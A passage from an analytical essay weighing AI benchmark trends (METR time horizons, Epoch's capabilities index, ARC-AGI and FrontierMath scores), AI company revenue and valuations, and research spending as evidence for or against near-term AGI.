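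The lack of hard tasks is a bigger problem. To place a model on the scale, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it solves, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set as nearly saturated. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which is almost four doublings, or more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy".

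METR responded on 20 November with a new set of tests that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models are weaker at tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

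### A broader index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A test stops being informative once models get nearly everything right, and its scores can't be compared with those on a harder replacement. Epoch gets around this by using models that have taken both. It assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's ability, C, and the test's difficulty, D:

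score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. Fitting this equation to all the scores together puts every model and every test on one scale. The zero and the size of a point are arbitrary.

Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on this index, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. When Epoch calculated the index from mathematics tests alone, Astra scored a record 170. On software engineering tests alone, it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. Which of two models is more capable can therefore depend on the subject, as with Astra and Fable 5.1, which are only two points apart overall.

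Epoch estimates that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The technology author Ramez Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five points have corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At Epoch's rate, that would mean a doubling every 4.3 months, well within the range of METR's own estimates. This agreement is reassuring about the measurement of test performance, but it doesn't help with abilities that neither organisation tests.

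### From almost nothing to almost everything

Scores on difficult tests can rise quickly. ARC-AGI-2, which François Chollet and his colleagues launched in March 2025, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. At first, ordinary language models scored about zero, and the best reasoning models scored below 5%. By October 2025 the best systems scored just under 30%, and in February 2026 Google reported 84.6% for its Gemini 3 Deep Think.

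FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. When Epoch launched it with 50 problems in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of the problems across all FrontierMath tiers, Epoch issued a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems. GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of those 43 problems (98%) in September, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because mistakes in the original answer key could have caused right answers to be marked wrong. But the rise from 5% to 98% would be mostly real even if only a few of the original problems were sound.

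These percentages exaggerate how much the models improved, though. In Epoch's equation, a test whose problems are all about equally hard has a large value of a, so a modest rise in C can take the score from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. At 14 points a year, the best models gained roughly 16 points on Epoch's index while FrontierMath Tier 4 went from almost unsolved to almost solved. Tests also saturate quickly partly because their designers aim just beyond what current systems can do, since a test that every model fails for ten years is no use for comparing models.

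Scores also depend on the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the grid puzzles, puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions. The best models scored under 1% when the test came out in March 2026. OpenAI advertises 99.9% for Astra, but the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, got that result only in a setup with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup that the foundation uses to compare companies. Both scores show very fast progress, but they give quite different impressions of how much is left to do.

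### Whether the graph should change anyone's mind

Nathan Witkin, a research writer at New York University, argues that we learn "almost nothing" from METR's graph about whether AI will replace knowledge workers or threaten humanity (Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*). When a reader asked how much the graph should change people's views, he answered that it should not change them at all. Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had already said that using the graph to predict what future AI will be able to do was misguided.

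Witkin objects that the people whose times define the scale are a small and biased sample. METR also reports that it measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, correcting the error would halve all the horizons but leave the doubling time the same. If the times were right for short tasks but ten times too long for the longest, the error would account for 3.3 doublings, half of the growth between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. An error that large seems unlikely, but METR can't rule out a smaller one without timing more people on long tasks.

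Even so, "zero" evidence is too strong, since it implies a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. If AI systems never got beyond 4-minute programming tasks, they wouldn't replace programmers, and the graph rules out that possibility. The likelihood ratio for superintelligence within a few years is much closer to 1, because programming tools could have improved this much without leading to superintelligence.

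Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar for reliability, and that AI still has plenty of room to improve on METR's tasks at 80% or 95%. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours, a quarter or less of its 50% horizon. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and it expects the same at higher levels of reliability. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

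A shorter time horizon that grows at the same rate only delays a forecast. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon and both double every four months, the 80% horizon is about nine months behind. Some jobs can use a system that fails half the time, because checking the result is much quicker than doing the work. Others need a success rate closer to 99.9%, and no measurement yet shows how fast AI is approaching that.

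### Tidy tasks and real work

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks are self-contained, involve no other people, come with clear instructions and have results that software can score. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result. It therefore warns that an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's working day. It compares its human test-takers to new hires or freelancers, who take longer than someone who already knows the project.

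Automatic scoring also tends to bias tests toward the kind of work at which AI is improving fastest. Reinforcement learning works best when software can check the answer, so tasks that are convenient for testing are also convenient for training. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels, and those measurements also need some way to score success.

Data from inside AI companies give an idea of the gap between test results and real work. Naam calculates that AI agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear or impossible requests. Projections from test scores gave task lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Part of the difference arises because the two measures time different people, and an expert who knows the code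 may work up to ten times as fast as METR's contractors. If the full tenfold difference applied, the projected task lengths would still be three or four times as long as the real ones.

Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. This slower growth would be a more serious problem for extrapolation than the 33-fold gap, which is only about five doublings. Doubling every four months would make up that difference in 20 months, but only if real work follows the same trend.

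OpenAI's figures give some support to both sides. Its agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of 4 to 8 hours, up from 13%. If the typical lengths in these groups are 2.8 and 5.7 hours and success follows the kind of curve METR uses, the 50% horizon (the task length at which agents succeed half the time) rose from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 10 minutes, doubling roughly every five or six months. The 80% horizon, where they succeed four times in five, rose only from 13 minutes to 16. On this rough estimate, the agents got much better at hard tasks but still failed too many easy ones. The 80% figures are especially uncertain because they describe tasks far shorter than those in the data.

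Changes in what people ask for can also hide progress. OpenAI notes that its staff may have given agents different work as the models improved. If the requests became harder, the success rate would understate the gain. Success also varied with the type of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of requests to monitor a model's training but only 25% of requests to write code for the systems that run models for users.

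Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's daily work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index, met the standard Epoch expects of its staff. One small organisation's tasks can't represent the whole economy, but the result makes it hard to treat a high index score as evidence that a model can do an office job.

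### How the sceptics' evidence has held up

Sceptics' conclusions from test scores deserve the same scrutiny. In the spring of 2025, some people who expected no AGI before 2030 pointed to ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that people could solve but on which nearly every model scored zero. They took this as proof that language models lacked general intelligence, but within a year the scores no longer supported that conclusion.

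A sceptic can correctly answer that the puzzles were never a test for AGI, as Chollet himself said. But anyone who would have counted low scores as evidence against near-term AGI has to count high scores as evidence for it. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance, thinks the scores are equally likely to stay low or rise, and would lower the estimate to 15% if they stayed low. That person has to raise it to 25% if the scores rise, because the two possible estimates must average 20%.

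A commenter in tdo's thread made a more accurate prediction in August 2025, when METR published GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The commenter called this strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast progress in which the 80% horizon reached 4 hours by the end of that year, and doubted that any model would reach that figure in 2025. None did, but Mythos Preview reached 4 hours in early 2026. The scenario was therefore only a few months off on METR's scale, though it was off by a factor of more than 100 on Naam's figures for real work.

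People who took the trend seriously were too cautious as well. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes its author's early 2026 forecast that the best 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below roughly 15. The long-run trend implied a little under 20. Opus 4.6 then came out, only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The author doesn't take that number literally but concluded that the forecast was too low.

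The same bias appears in a larger group. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with good forecasting records, said in 2026 that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that AI will take years to do well on the next test. It is a weaker reason to distrust the same experts about AGI, since they could underestimate how fast scores rise and still be right that the scores mean little beyond the tests.

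### A scale with no mark for the goal

Neither METR's scale nor Epoch's index has a value that corresponds to superintelligence, a problem Karnofsky raised about measures of AI in general in his 2021 essay *Are We "Trending Toward" Transformative AI?* Epoch scores Astra at 166 but can't say whether a superintelligence would score 200 or 2,000, or whether the current mix of tests would register one at all.

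Forecasters who predict a date from a trend therefore have to choose the threshold themselves. *METR time horizons now 10x year* takes the faster growth in METR's January figures to suggest AGI in about three years, though its author expects growth to slow. Three years of tenfold annual growth would take Opus 4.5's horizon from 5 hours 20 minutes to about 5,300 hours, or more than two and a half years of full-time work. Software that could do programming projects of that size would be extraordinary, but it might not be able to do other kinds of work, such as running a hospital.

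Making the tests harder doesn't remove the difficulty. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that nobody can forecast the scores of AI systems in 2035, because tests hard enough to challenge them don't exist yet. It praises METR for linking easy and hard tasks on one scale but argues that the resulting graph provides little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts. To extend the scale, somebody has to write longer tasks, find people to do them and decide what counts as success. DeepMind's definition of superintelligence begins at tasks that take a team of experts ten years, and nobody could time people on such tasks soon enough for the results to be useful.

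METR's judgement tasks offer a more modest set of milestones. No AI system has yet designed a test that METR's own researchers found useful. Doing so would show that a system can do a recognisable part of their job, whatever its time horizon. It would still be far from superintelligence, but people could agree beforehand on what the result would mean.

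## Whether AI revenue is evidence of far greater capabilities

Unlike METR's scale and Epoch's index, revenue has a rough upper limit. World output is about $111 trillion a year, so an industry earning tens of trillions would have to do a large part of the world's work. Revenue also depends on customers, who pay for what a product does for them, whatever its test scores. Schubert (2026) therefore argues in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* that growing sales are perhaps the most direct empirical evidence that AI will make up a large share of the economy within a decade.

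### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Most of the published figures are run rates, which are a company's recent revenue, typically the last month's, scaled up to a full year (Willison, 2026). When sales are growing fast, the run rate is far higher than the company's actual revenue for the year. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of about $9 billion, but its revenue for the year was $4.6 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*.

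Anthropic announced several of its run rates, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* gives two more from the documents for the company's stock-market listing. The July figure comes from one unnamed person quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). OpenAI is still privately owned and publishes less. Epoch AI's newsletter *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) gives combined totals for the two companies in the earlier years. The table's estimates for OpenAI are those totals minus Anthropic's share.

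| Date | OpenAI run rate | Anthropic run rate |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | about $2 billion (estimate) | about $0.1 billion (estimate) |
| End of 2024 | about $5.5 billion (estimate) | about $1 billion (estimate) |
| End of 2025 | about $21 billion (estimate) | about $9 billion (company) |
| April 2026 | no figure | over $30 billion (company) |
| May 2026 | no figure | over $47 billion (company) |
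| July–August 2026 | over $40 billion (press report) | over $65 billion (unnamed source) |
| End of September 2026 | about $50 billion or nearly $70 billion (unnamed sources) | about $71 billion (company) |
| End of October 2026 | no figure | about $81 billion (company) |

The two September figures for OpenAI's annualized revenue, or run rate, are hard to reconcile. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported nearly $70 billion, while Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* says the company told investors it was roughly $50 billion. OpenAI's revenue for the third quarter was about $10 billion. A run rate of $70 billion would mean $5.8 billion in September alone, leaving $4.2 billion for July and August together, less than OpenAI earned in an average two months of the previous quarter. The higher figure probably counts something else, such as subscriptions customers have agreed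 to but not yet paid for.

The growth trend depends heavily on which September figure for OpenAI is used. You and Bye put the combined run rate at $105 billion in August. About two months later, the total was $121 billion using the lower figure, a pace that would multiply it by 2.3 in a year, or $141 billion using the higher one, a pace that would multiply it by 5.9. The companies also count revenue differently. When customers buy through a cloud provider, Anthropic books the full price, while OpenAI books only the part that the provider passes on.

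Even so, nobody seriously disputes that revenue has grown extremely fast. You and Bye find that the combined run rate tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew another 3.5-fold by August 2026. They note that technology companies with over $1 billion in revenue very rarely grow by more than 100% a year.

Anthropic's growth has slowed since the spring. Its quarterly revenue rose by more than 140% in the second quarter and by about 47% in the third, to roughly $17 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still grow by a factor of about 4.7 in a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter, and October's rise from $71 billion to $81 billion fits that so far.

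### Whether sales are better evidence than test scores

A developer can train a model on problems that resemble a test, and the score will rise even if the model is no more useful. It is much harder to get thousands of companies to keep paying for something that doesn't help them. More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue over the year to September, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

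A company can buy revenue by selling below cost, though. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that OpenAI made an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter. Some of that loss came from research on future models, so it doesn't show that OpenAI charges customers less than it costs to serve them. The evidence against below-cost pricing is clearer for Anthropic, which lost only $567 million on revenue of $17 billion. Of the $80.7 billion net loss in the headline of Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026), $72.4 billion was an accounting charge rather than a subsidy to customers. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and their value rose with the company's. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, estimates that Anthropic kept about 44% of its second-quarter revenue after the direct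 costs of providing the service.

Some sceptics say that sales reflect hype. Schubert replies that hype explains high valuations better than it explains high consumption, since people who use AI every day are unlikely to be wrong about whether it helps them. This is convincing for people who pay for their own subscriptions, but less so for large companies, where the people who sign the contract often don't use the product and may have a budget for trying out AI.

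Revenue is also a poor measure of ability because it is price multiplied by quantity. If the cost of AI work falls to a quarter each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, and prices fall with it, a company whose revenue quadruples in a year must be selling 16 times as much work. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, says people should count tokens, not revenue, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public*. He has an interest in saying so, since Anthropic earns more and OpenAI charges less, but he is right that revenue can understate growth in use.

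If competition drove prices low enough, AI could do most intellectual work and still earn little. Farming, for example, feeds everyone but makes up only about 4% of world output. Many economists also doubt that very capable AI would transform output quickly. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey described by Schubert, economists expected the economy to grow by just 3.5% a year by 2050, even if AI outperformed top humans at research, coding and leadership by 2030. Schubert suspects that they hadn't thought hard about it, though a commenter on his post points out that the sample seems to consist of economists who work on AI's effects. If the economists are right, AGI could arrive without AI revenue coming close to world output, so slower sales growth wouldn't show that AGI is far away.

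### Extending the line to the size of the world economy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tried the simplest possible extrapolation in December 2025. It took the revenue of the leading AI companies to be about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. To reach $100 trillion, revenue has to grow 5,000-fold, which takes

ln(5,000) / ln(4.1) = 6.0 years

or until around the end of 2031. You and Bye did a similar calculation in August 2026 with a growth rate of 3 times a year, and also needed about six years to reach the size of the world economy.

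Both groups doubt their own results. The AI Futures Project called the method somewhat silly, because every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off. It still gave the method some weight because AI could in principle do everything. But it noted that revenue trends change all the time and that nobody knows how much revenue would correspond to AGI. It based its main forecast on METR's time horizons instead. You and Bye call their calculation very naive and not really a reasonable forecast. They use it to show that within six years either growth will slow or AI will have dramatically reshaped the economy.

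The result depends almost entirely on the growth rate. Starting from $105 billion in August 2026, and ignoring growth in the rest of the economy, AI revenue would reach $111 trillion as follows:

| Yearly growth | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6.3 | end of 2032 |
| 2 times | 10 | 2036 |
| 50% | 17 | 2043 |
| 25% | 31 | 2057 |

Companies usually move down this table as they get larger. JoshYou, a commenter on Schubert's post, quotes data on fast-growing software companies, whose growth rates tended to fall by a third to a half each time their revenue doubled. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with combined annual revenue of $105 billion, tripling every year, and then followed this pattern, they would earn between about $1.5 trillion and $3.2 trillion a year after six years. That would be only 1% to 3% of world output. So far the two companies have not followed the pattern,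 since they grew faster in 2025 than in 2024 and faster again in 2026.

You and Bye think this acceleration could mean either that AI is on its way to automating the whole economy or that it has only crossed one important threshold. They suspect that around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, coding agents, which carry out programming tasks on their own, became good enough for many companies to want them. OpenAI's revenue jumped in a similar way after ChatGPT came out, from about $28 million in 2022 to a run rate of $1 billion in 2023, before growth slowed to a threefold increase in 2024. If coding agents follow the same course, growth will slow until AI crosses another threshold, and we can't tell from past revenue when that will happen.

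You and Bye also distinguish between progress, which makes AI more useful, and diffusion, in which more people start using existing AI. They estimate that if combined revenue passed $300 billion by August 2027 and progress then stopped, AI would still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry. If so, sales could keep growing for years after the models stopped improving. A trillion dollars of revenue in 2030 would show that the AI of 2027 had been very useful, but it might be only weak evidence of how capable AI was in 2030.

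### The sandwich chain

In May 2026, a commenter on Schubert's post argued that this kind of projection proves nothing about AI, because it gives absurd results for any growing company. The commenter's example was Jersey Mike's Subs, an American sandwich chain whose revenue rose from $2.68 billion in 2022 to $4.2 billion in 2025. At that rate, its revenue would eventually exceed the output of the United States and then of the world. One could claim that a sandwich chain could grow that large only by inventing AGI, and that its growth is therefore evidence that it will do so.

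The commenter ran the same projection for Anthropic, whose run rate had grown 300-fold in three years, from $100 million to $30 billion. At that pace, it would reach $9 trillion in three more years and $2.7 quadrillion, or 24 times world output, in six. The world economy's own trend is much slower, so the two projections can't both be right.

Some of the commenter's arithmetic is wrong. The sandwich chain grew by about 16% a year, which the commenter rounds to 15%. At either rate, its revenue would pass the present output of the United States after about 60 years, not the 30 the commenter gives. After 30 years, it would be only about $280–375 billion. The world economy would have to grow by about 70% a year, not the commenter's 54%, to grow 24-fold in six years.

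The argument survives these slips, because it works for any company that grows faster than the economy around it. It shows that nobody can start from a revenue figure that would be impossible without AGI and reason back to the conclusion that AGI is coming. Whether revenue will ever reach that figure is the very thing in dispute. (The commenter also wants a causal explanation of why the growth would continue, a demand that applies to trends in general.)

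According to a reply in the same thread, AI revenue can grow in a way that sandwich revenue can't. A sandwich chain grows by selling more of the same product, so people's appetite for sandwiches limits its sales long before they reach the size of the economy. An AI company can grow by selling its product for kinds of work that the product couldn't do before. If AI revenue came close to world output, AI would have to be doing a very wide range of jobs, which would be strong evidence that it was AGI or something like it.

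The sandwich chain projection also requires about 60 more years of unbroken growth, while the AI projection requires about six. If both trends are three years old and follow Lindy's law, the chance of lasting that long is 3/(3 + 6), or one in three, for the AI trend and 3/(3 + 60), or about one in 21, for the sandwich chain. Lindy's law is a crude guide, but a sensible person could take the AI projection seriously and still dismiss the one for the sandwich chain.

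The reply assumes that AI revenue measures usefulness across all kinds of work, which is only partly true so far. Anthropic's customers use Claude for research and analysis as well as programming, but its five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue, and You and Bye link the acceleration of 2026 to coding. If the world had 30 million professional programmers earning an average of $50,000 a year, their combined pay would be $1.5 trillion. A tool that cost a tenth of that would bring in $150 billion, more than the $121 billion combined run rate at the end of September. AI could therefore earn its present revenue without being useful for much besides programming. Programming could not account for revenue of several trillion dollars, so growth to that level would be stronger evidence than the growth so far.

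### If AI were only a very lucrative product

High AI revenue can raise the probability of near-term AGI considerably, because it counts against the possibility that AI would be a modest business. Like better products, it does little to distinguish near-term AGI from an extremely lucrative ordinary technology, since it would be about equally likely in either case. Suppose someone in 2023 gave near-term AGI a 10% chance, an extremely lucrative ordinary technology 10% and a modest business 80%. The revenue of 2026 practically rules out the modest business. If that revenue is equally likely in the other two cases, the probability of near-term AGI rises from 10% to 50%. Someone who had instead given the lucrative technology 60% and the modest business 30% would move only from 10% to about 14%.

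How much the revenue should change people's minds depends on how much they expected AI to earn. A sceptic who called language models a toy in 2023 should update a lot, but one who compared them to electricity or the internet should update much less, because those technologies also created huge industries. A sceptic who switched from the first view to the second after seeing the sales figures cannot fairly claim to have expected them.

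JoshYou writes that revenue growth has ruled out the possibility that language models are just the next technology on the scale of the internet or smartphones, whose leading companies earn about $1 trillion a year. This claim is too strong. At the end of September, OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue was about an eighth of that level. It grew unusually fast, but a technology can spread quickly because customers already have computers and internet connections. Its revenue may then level off at an ordinary size.

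Evidence about what customers get for their money also favours a more modest reading of AI revenue. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. Most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, whether or not the work leads to a finished product, so a software company could pay for nearly three times as much coding activity and release only 30% more software. If this is typical, AI revenue is a better measure of how much work AI does than of how much that work is worth.

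In August 2026, the consulting firm McKinsey reported that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37%. Many buyers are apparently still paying for AI before they see a return.

AI may still be useful to the companies that see no effect on their profits. If all the companies in an industry become more efficient, competition can force them to pass the savings on to customers, leaving profits unchanged. New technologies also tend to pay off only after companies have reorganised their work around them. And McKinsey's figure is only the share of companies that see an effect, so it would stay the same if the effect doubled at each of them. Still, if AI were already close to doing whole jobs, more than 37% of companies would probably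 have noticed it in their profits.

### What investors expect

Investors, who have their own money at stake and see the same revenue figures as everyone else, valued Anthropic at $965 billion in mid-2026. PitchBook calculates that this price makes sense if Anthropic has revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030 and keeps 40–50% of it after direct costs. Reaching that revenue from October's run rate of $81 billion would require growth of roughly 50–60% a year, which is extremely fast for a company of Anthropic's size but far slower than tripling. If revenue tripled every year, it would reach about $4.6 trillion in 2030.

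Anthropic's price has since risen. Its shares began trading in November, and its market value reached $1.8 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable. If the revenue investors need has risen in proportion, they now expect revenue of about $640–840 billion in 2030. That is less than 1% of world output, which is consistent with AI being a very lucrative but ordinary technology.

A share price is an average over many possible futures, however, so it can include a fair chance of something much larger. The sandwich-chain commenter worked out what Anthropic would be worth if its revenue really did reach $9 trillion in 2029. Suppose that investors would then pay only one year's revenue for the whole company, and that they discount future money by 25% a year. The company would be worth

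$9 trillion / 1.25³ = $4.6 trillion

today. With a more normal price relative to revenue and a discount of 15%, the commenter puts the value at more than $20 trillion. If the shares were worthless in every other future, a market value of $1.8 trillion would imply a chance of 39% on the first set of assumptions and at most 9% on the second. Since the shares would be worth a good deal in many other futures too, the true figures must be lower. Investors evidently don't expect the trend of the past three years to continue for another three.

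Investors might still think AGI is likely but expect that shareholders might gain little from it. Governments could tax or take over a company that built it, or several companies could build it at once and compete away the profits. Valuations also change a lot for reasons unrelated to AGI. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that, shortly before the listing, some investors lowered their estimate of Anthropic's value from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week. The market is therefore better evidence about Anthropic's future sales than about what AI will be able to do.

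### The bets on Anthropic's revenue

The commenter also offered to bet a token sum, such as $20 to the winner's chosen charity. One proposed bet was that Anthropic's run rate would not reach $125 billion by the end of 2026, and another was that it would be below $200 billion on 1 June 2027. Both thresholds come from extrapolating the previous three years' growth, about 570% a year, from April's run rate of $30 billion.

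The sceptical side will probably win the first bet. Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion on 31 October, and it would have to grow by 24% in each of the last two months of the year for the sceptical side to lose. It grew by 14% in October, and at that pace it would end the year at about $105 billion.

The outcome of the second bet is less certain. To reach $200 billion by June, Anthropic's run rate would have to grow just under 14% a month for seven months. At October's pace it would reach about $204 billion, but October's growth was unusually fast. Growth averaged a little under 8% a month between the end of July and the end of October, and at that pace the run rate would be only about $135 billion in June.

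The commenter later proposed a similar bet on booked revenue, which would reach $70–80 billion in one quarter in the first half of 2027 if the trend held. Anthropic booked about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Even if its booked revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, it would reach only about $54 billion in the second quarter of 2027.

Simple extrapolation has still done better than these odds suggest. It predicted a run rate of about $88 billion at the end of October, only 9% above the actual figure. But growth was fastest in the first few weeks after April's figure, and from May to October the run rate grew at a pace closer to 3.3-fold a year.

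The professional forecasts that the commenter cited against extrapolation may turn out to be less accurate than extrapolation. According to a leaked document, Anthropic had projected revenue of about $150 billion for 2029. Its revenue would need to grow by only about 26% a year from October's run rate to reach that figure, and it grew by nearly that much in the three months to the end of October.

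## Whether research spending can keep the gains coming

The second premise of the argument from product gains is that research spending will sustain the improvement. AI companies get money from customers and investors and spend much of it on research. The research improves the products, and better products bring more sales, which help pay for more research. Investors let the companies spend money before sales bring it in, because they expect people to buy the improved products later.

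Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing illustrates this loop. In the first half of 2026, the company had $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $8.95 billion on computing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), at most 27% of that computing served paying customers, and at least 66% went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. After paying for marketing, partners' fees and the costs of serving customers, the company kept 66 cents of every dollar of revenue, up from 2 cents a year before. That was enough to cover all its research computing, but not all its remaining costs as well.

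Customers therefore already pay for most of Anthropic's research, but its plans depend on sales it hasn't made yet. Tom's Hardware puts Anthropic's contracts for future computing at roughly $800 billion in total. The five largest would cost about $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers deliver, well above October's run rate of $81 billion. Other AI companies depend on outside money even now. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that AI companies fund most of their spending with money raised on investors' expectations rather than with current revenue.

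Some of the money also circulates among the same companies. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) reports that Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, and that they and Microsoft sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it. Their spending and Anthropic's are therefore not independent signs of confidence in AI.

### What large budgets show

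Large budgets show that investors expect a good return, but investors can expect one without thinking that superintelligence is likely. Suppose an investor sees a 10% chance of getting back 50 times the stake and a 90% chance of losing it all. The average return is five times the stake, so the bet is attractive even though it will probably fail.

Companies may also spend on AI to protect their existing businesses. Growth in Google's search revenue fell from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 12% in the third, partly because people read AI summaries instead of clicking on links. Google would have to invest heavily in AI to defend its search business even if nobody there believed in AGI.

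The spending is still some evidence that the gains will continue. Company leaders see unreleased models, and they would be less willing to sign contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars if those models had stopped improving. But this is mostly evidence about products in the next few years. The partners in the fusion reactor ITER have also committed billions, and their spending doesn't show whether fusion will produce cheap electricity.

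### Why equal gains cost more each time

In a 2020 study, the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that keeping a technology improving steadily has usually taken ever more researchers. Their best-known example is Moore's law. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that sustaining Moore's law took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. He also gives a steeper example from medicine. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and to less than one in the 2000s.

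These findings mean that steady gains can depend on rising effort, not that progress stops. Anyone who projects the gains therefore has to project the effort as well.

The dependence is especially strong if ability rises with the logarithm of the inputs:

ability = a × ln(inputs) + b

Doubling the inputs then always adds the same amount, a × ln 2. Going from 1,000 units to 2,000 brings the same improvement as going from 1 to 2, but takes a thousand times as much additional input.

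Epoch's index of AI capabilities roughly follows this pattern. Cunningham and colleagues estimate *a* at about 6.5 points when the input is effective compute, so a tenfold increase in effective compute would add 6.5 × ln 10, or about 15 points. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold each year, which fits well with the index's actual rise of about 14 points a year.

They also allow a rough estimate of what would happen if investment stopped growing. If chips and methods kept improving at past rates, they would still multiply effective compute by about 4.5 a year, which would add 10 points a year to the index instead of 15. If five points still correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon, as Naam found, progress would clearly slow but be far from stalling, with the horizon doubling every six months instead of every four.

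The real slowdown would probably be worse, because with less growth in computing power, researchers could test fewer ideas for better methods. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models.

### When spending would reach the size of the world economy

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta build most of the data centres on which AI companies depend. These serve customers as well as researchers, so the four companies' capital spending is only a rough guide to research budgets. By the Financial Times' count after their first-quarter results, they planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the $410 billion of 2025. If the spending kept growing by 77% a year, it would equal today's world output of $111 trillion in

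ln(111,000 / 725) / ln(1.77) = 8.8 years

or in 2035. Long before that, it would leave no money for any other investment. The world puts only about a quarter of its output into investment of every kind, from houses to railways, and the four companies would reach that amount in less than six and a half years. This trend has to bend, unless AI first makes the world economy grow at a pace it has never come close to.

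The slowdown in spending had not arrived by the autumn of 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Their plans for the whole year were $720–740 billion, slightly less than in July because Microsoft had lowered its figure by $5 billion. But *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft still had more demand than it could serve and was waiting for suppliers to deliver capacity.

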